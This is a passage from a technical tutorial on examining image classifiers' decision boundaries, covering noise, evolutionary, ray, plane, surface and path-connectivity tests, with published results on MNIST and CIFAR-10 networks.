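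The proof may therefore not apply to ordinary classifiers, but the experiments are consistent with its result. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A convolutional network called DenseNet labelled random images "bird" across whole planes, while a vision transformer, which has a different design, labelled them "frog" or "automobile", so the label seems to depend more on the network than on the image.

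### Searching for confident mistakes

Random sampling misses rare images, even those the classifier is very confident about. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for such images with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm starts from random images and keeps the one with the highest confidence so far for each digit. It then repeatedly picks one of these, changes about a tenth of its pixels, and keeps the new version for any digit on which its confidence is higher.

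Their MNIST classifier misread only 0.94 per cent of test digits. Within 50 generations, every run had produced images for all ten digits that looked like static but that the classifier labelled with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. A second version of the algorithm drew regular patterns instead. Its images for 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half, but they still didn't look like digits.

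Nguyen and colleagues then tried to correct the fault by adding 6,000 of these images to the training set under an eleventh label and retraining the network. They ran the search again and repeated the process, adding 1,000 new images each time. By the fifteenth network, such images made up a quarter of the training set, yet the search still found new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

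When the researchers ran images evolved for one network through a second that differed only in its starting weights, the second network gave 46 per cent of them the same label. Both networks had at least 99 per cent confidence in their labels for 27 per cent of the images.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides up the whole input space, so a digit's zone can be much larger than the part its training images occupy, and an image deep inside the zone can get high confidence without resembling them. The search proves that such images exist but does not measure how common they are. Nor do 10,000 noise images labelled 8 show that all static gets an 8. The last row of the table also shows the limits of sampling noise. Hein and colleagues raised the average confidence on their noise images from 46 to 100 per cent by changing each pixel by up to 0.3.

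### The ray test

A ray test follows a straight line through the input space and records the label and confidence along it. Multiplying every pixel of an image *x* by a growing number α, for example, gives a ray that starts at the all-white image and passes through *x*. Hein and colleagues proved that, for a large class of networks, confidence approaches 100 per cent along almost every such ray. The argument has four steps:

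1. A ReLU network cuts the space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.
2. Each region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can never return to it. After a finite number of crossings, the ray stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the score for digit *k* is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the list of weights for that digit and aₖ is the constant. The digit with the largest vₖ · x takes the lead, and its lead keeps growing with α.
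4. Softmax turns an ever larger lead into a confidence ever closer to 100 per cent.

The theorem covers networks with ReLU or a close variant, including those with convolutional layers and the usual kinds of pooling, as long as the last layer is linear. It also requires that no two digits have identical weights in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It holds in almost every direction, except the rare ones in which two digits tie exactly. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays the effect. Hein and colleagues also show that the result does not hold for classifiers whose scores are sums of radial basis functions centred on the training images. With ten labels, the confidence of such a classifier falls to about 10 per cent far from the data.

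The theorem's most important condition is that α can grow without limit, which is impossible with images. No two points in the input space are more than 28 apart, and the ray leaves the cube as soon as its darkest pixel reaches 1. For uniform static that happens almost immediately, because the darkest of 784 random pixels is typically above 0.99. The ray therefore never reaches the theorem's limit inside the input space, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

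High confidence did not require going very far, however. In 10,000 trials, Hein and colleagues took an image of uniform noise and looked for the smallest multiplier α, of at least 1, that gave 99.9 per cent confidence. The median for the ordinary MNIST network was only 1.5. They then brought the images back into the cube by setting every pixel above 1 to 1, and 98.7 per cent of them still had a confidence above 95 per cent. With α = 1.5, the clipped image is static with an average pixel value of about 0.67 instead of 0.5, only 5.4 units from where it started, so making static darker was enough to make the classifier very confident. For the ACET network, the median α was 3 × 10¹⁵, and none of the clipped images passed 95 per cent.

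A developer can avoid clipping by drawing the line from a test digit to a random image. Every point on the line is a weighted average of two valid images, so its pixels stay between 0 and 1. If the random image is uniform noise, the line is about 16 units long. Classifying 100 points along it shows how far the digit's label extends in that direction and which label replaces it. Each line covers only one direction in a 784-dimensional space, so the test needs many random images for each digit, and even then it will usually miss the nearest boundary.

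### The plane test

A flat plane through three real images needs no decoder and keeps distances true. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the images, and let

v = x₂ − x₁ and u = (x₃ − x₁) − [(x₃ − x₁)·v / v·v] v.

The second formula removes the part of x₃ − x₁ that runs along *v*, so *u* and *v* are perpendicular. The program then colours the point (s, t) by the classifier's label for

x₁ + s·v/‖v‖ + t·u/‖u‖.

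Distances on the plot equal distances in the input space. The three real images appear exactly, so the colours at the triangle's corners show the classifier's labels for the original images. A decision map shows its labels for rebuilt images instead. Each point inside the triangle is a weighted average of the three images. Outside the triangle, some pixel values may fall below 0 or above 1, and the plot should shade the areas where they do.

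The blends look no more like handwriting than a decoder's blurred images do. The image halfway between a 4 and a 7 shows both digits in grey, one on top of the other. Each plane also covers very little of the input space. The 10,000 MNIST test images define about 167 billion planes, so a developer has to draw a random sample or choose images to answer a particular question.

Somepalli and colleagues used such planes to test whether retraining a network from new random weights produces the same regions. They took 500 sets of three CIFAR-10 training images and classified 2,500 points on the plane through each set, covering an area that extends slightly beyond the three images. They scored each pair of networks by the share of points that both gave the same label. For each network design, they compared networks from five training runs.

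| Network | Same label after retraining | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18 networks with 95.3 per cent accuracy must agree on at least 90.6 per cent of test photographs, because each is wrong on only 4.7 per cent. On the planes, they disagreed on about one point in six. High accuracy therefore does not determine how a network labels the points between images. MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the vision transformer but less consistent.

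Somepalli and colleagues describe the regions as strongly similar across runs, which is fair for the convolutional networks, especially wide ones. But the scores are inflated for all the networks, because the planes pass through training images whose labels the networks have learned, and agreement near those images is almost guaranteed. Different convolutional designs also produced similar regions, while the transformer, MLP-Mixer and a plain fully connected network differed from them and from one another. The label of a point between real images can thus depend on the classifier's design and random seed, and in a decision map it also depends on the decoder.

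Somepalli and colleagues used the same planes to measure fragmentation, counting the connected regions on each of 1,000 planes for ResNet-18 networks of different widths. When 20 per cent of the training labels were deliberately wrong, the count peaked sharply at a width of 10, where the network was only just large enough to fit most of its training data. The count was much lower at the standard width of 64. Agreement between training runs also fell sharply near the peak. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) repeated the measurement with another convolutional network and found closely matching results.

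This test doesn't use the decoder, so any small regions on a plane come from the classifier. Two regions of the same colour may still connect outside the plane, as the arms of the U-shaped zone did.

### Planes chosen to find the nearest boundary

A plane through three images may miss the boundary closest to any of them. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, instead choose directions in which the boundary is near. Working directly in the input space avoids the distortions of a projection. Their method works as follows:

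1. Find the smallest change to a test image that alters its label.
2. Find the smallest such change that is perpendicular to the first.
3. Continue in the same way, keeping each new change perpendicular to all the earlier ones, up to 50 directions.
4. Pick 100 random directions that combine those already found, and search along each for the boundary.
5. Draw flat cross-sections through the image, shading the areas where pixels leave their allowed range.

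The experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the label of every image changed within 0.5 units along each of the first ten directions, in an input space whose longest diagonal is about 55 units. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly as more directions were added, and in most cases it was not much greater between the directions than along them. The images therefore lie close to a boundary across a large set of directions, not just along a few isolated ones.

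Paiton and colleagues also tested a network trained on images altered to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. Its accuracy was 91 per cent on unaltered images and still 65 per cent at 0.5 units along the nearest direction. Training affected the distances more than the network's design or accuracy did.

Finding the smallest possible changes is infeasible, so the real boundary may be even closer. In the ordinary network, some random directions reached the edge of the allowed pixel range before the boundary, and the reported distances exclude those directions. The detailed results are for colour photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each, but the researchers also ran control experiments on MNIST and report consistent trends.

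### The surface test

The decoded surface shows one set of small changes, those an autoencoder can make by moving its code. A surface test compares them with changes that leave the surface. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, searched for both kinds:

- For an ordinary change, they altered each pixel by up to 0.3 until the label changed.
- For a change along the surface, they encoded the image as ten numbers, altered each number by up to 0.3, and decoded the result.

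They trained a separate encoder and decoder for each label, so that a changed 5 would remain a 5. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, slanted, scaled and rotated at random. They generated these images themselves, so they knew the exact surface. For handwritten digits from EMNIST, they approximated the surface around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

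Ordinary changes moved images off the surface almost at right angles. On FONTS, the nearest point on the surface to an altered letter was nearly always the original letter. These changes looked like faint noise. Changes along the surface were harder to find and usually altered the pixels more, but they made visual sense. One, for example, removed the tail of an 8. Stutz and colleagues regard the resulting mistakes as ordinary classification errors, because somebody could have written the altered image.

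The right angles are not very surprising, because a completely random direction in 784 dimensions has on average only 10/784, or 1.3 per cent, of its squared length along a ten-dimensional surface. With the 50 directions used for EMNIST, the average is still only 6.4 per cent. Almost any change that ignores the surface will therefore leave it steeply. For a decision map, it is more useful to know that small changes off the surface alter labels so easily, because this is why the map overstates distances to the boundary.

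A developer can measure this with the autoencoder behind the map. Starting from a rebuilt digit *g*(*z*), the program looks for the smallest label-changing change δ to its pixels and the smallest change ζ to its code. The ratio

‖g(z + ζ) − g(z)‖ / ‖δ‖

compares the two in the same units. A ratio of 10 means that the boundary is ten times as far away along the surface as in the nearest direction found. Both searches can miss the smallest change, so the ratio is an estimate. It also applies only to this decoder, and the image reached along the surface may really have turned into another digit, in which case the classifier was right to change its label.

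### Whether two islands belong to one zone

If a decision map shows two islands of the same colour, a developer can look for a path between them through the rest of the input space. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes a simple procedure that first tries the straight line between two images with the same label. If the line leaves the zone for that label, the procedure moves the midpoint back into the zone and tries again with the straight lines from each image to the new midpoint.

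*On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) reports a similar test on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. When a straight line didn't join two images with the same label, the researchers used a method from chemistry called the nudged elastic band. It places a chain of images along the line, moves each one to raise the classifier's confidence in the desired label, and uses a spring-like force to keep them roughly evenly spaced. Straight lines joined 19 of the 25 pairs tested, and curved paths joined the other 6.

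These results suggest that many islands on decision maps are parts of a single zone, cut apart by the decoded surface. But the study tested only 25 pairs, and if a tenth of all pairs had no path, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about 7 per cent of the time. The study used one network and one set of photographs, and it calls for more experiments before anyone draws strong conclusions. It also tested real images, whereas an island in a gap on the map may contain only decoded ones. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, from 2024, works towards a theoretical explanation. It defines a path as connected only if the loss is low at every point. If the loss limit is low enough, this is stricter than requiring the same label. With cross-entropy loss, for example, a limit of 0.1 would keep the confidence above 90 per cent along the whole path.

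To test whether two islands are connected, a developer can decode a point from each and run the same search between the two images. The program should keep all pixels between 0 and 1 and classify many points along the final path, because a narrow strip with another label could lie between widely spaced points. If the search finds a path, the islands belong to one zone. Otherwise, they may still be connected by a path it missed.

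With house numbers, a straight line between two images of the same digit may leave that digit's zone. Halfway between an image and its exact negative, every pixel is 0.5, whatever the digit. The same plain grey image therefore lies between a light 3 and its dark negative and between a light 7 and its negative. The classifier gives that grey image only one label, so at least one of the two lines must leave its digit's zone. A curved path inside the zone may still connect the two images. Even then, the islands can be useful to a developer, because they separate two kinds of image that the classifier may handle differently.

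### Choosing a test

| Question | Test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels does static get? | Noise test, with several kinds of noise | Describes only the noise used |
| Can an unreadable image get high confidence? | Evolutionary search | Does not show how common such images are |
| How do label and confidence change on the way from a digit to static? | Ray test, within the pixel limits | One direction at a time |
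| Which labels lie between three particular images? | Plane test | Shows blends, not handwriting |
| Would a retrained classifier give the same labels there? | Plane test with several trained networks | Agreement near training images raises the score |
| How close is the nearest boundary to a digit? | Search for the smallest label-changing change | Gives an upper limit on the distance |
| How much farther away does the boundary look on the map? | Surface test | Depends on the decoder |
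| Are two islands parts of one zone? | Path search | Failure to find a path proves nothing |
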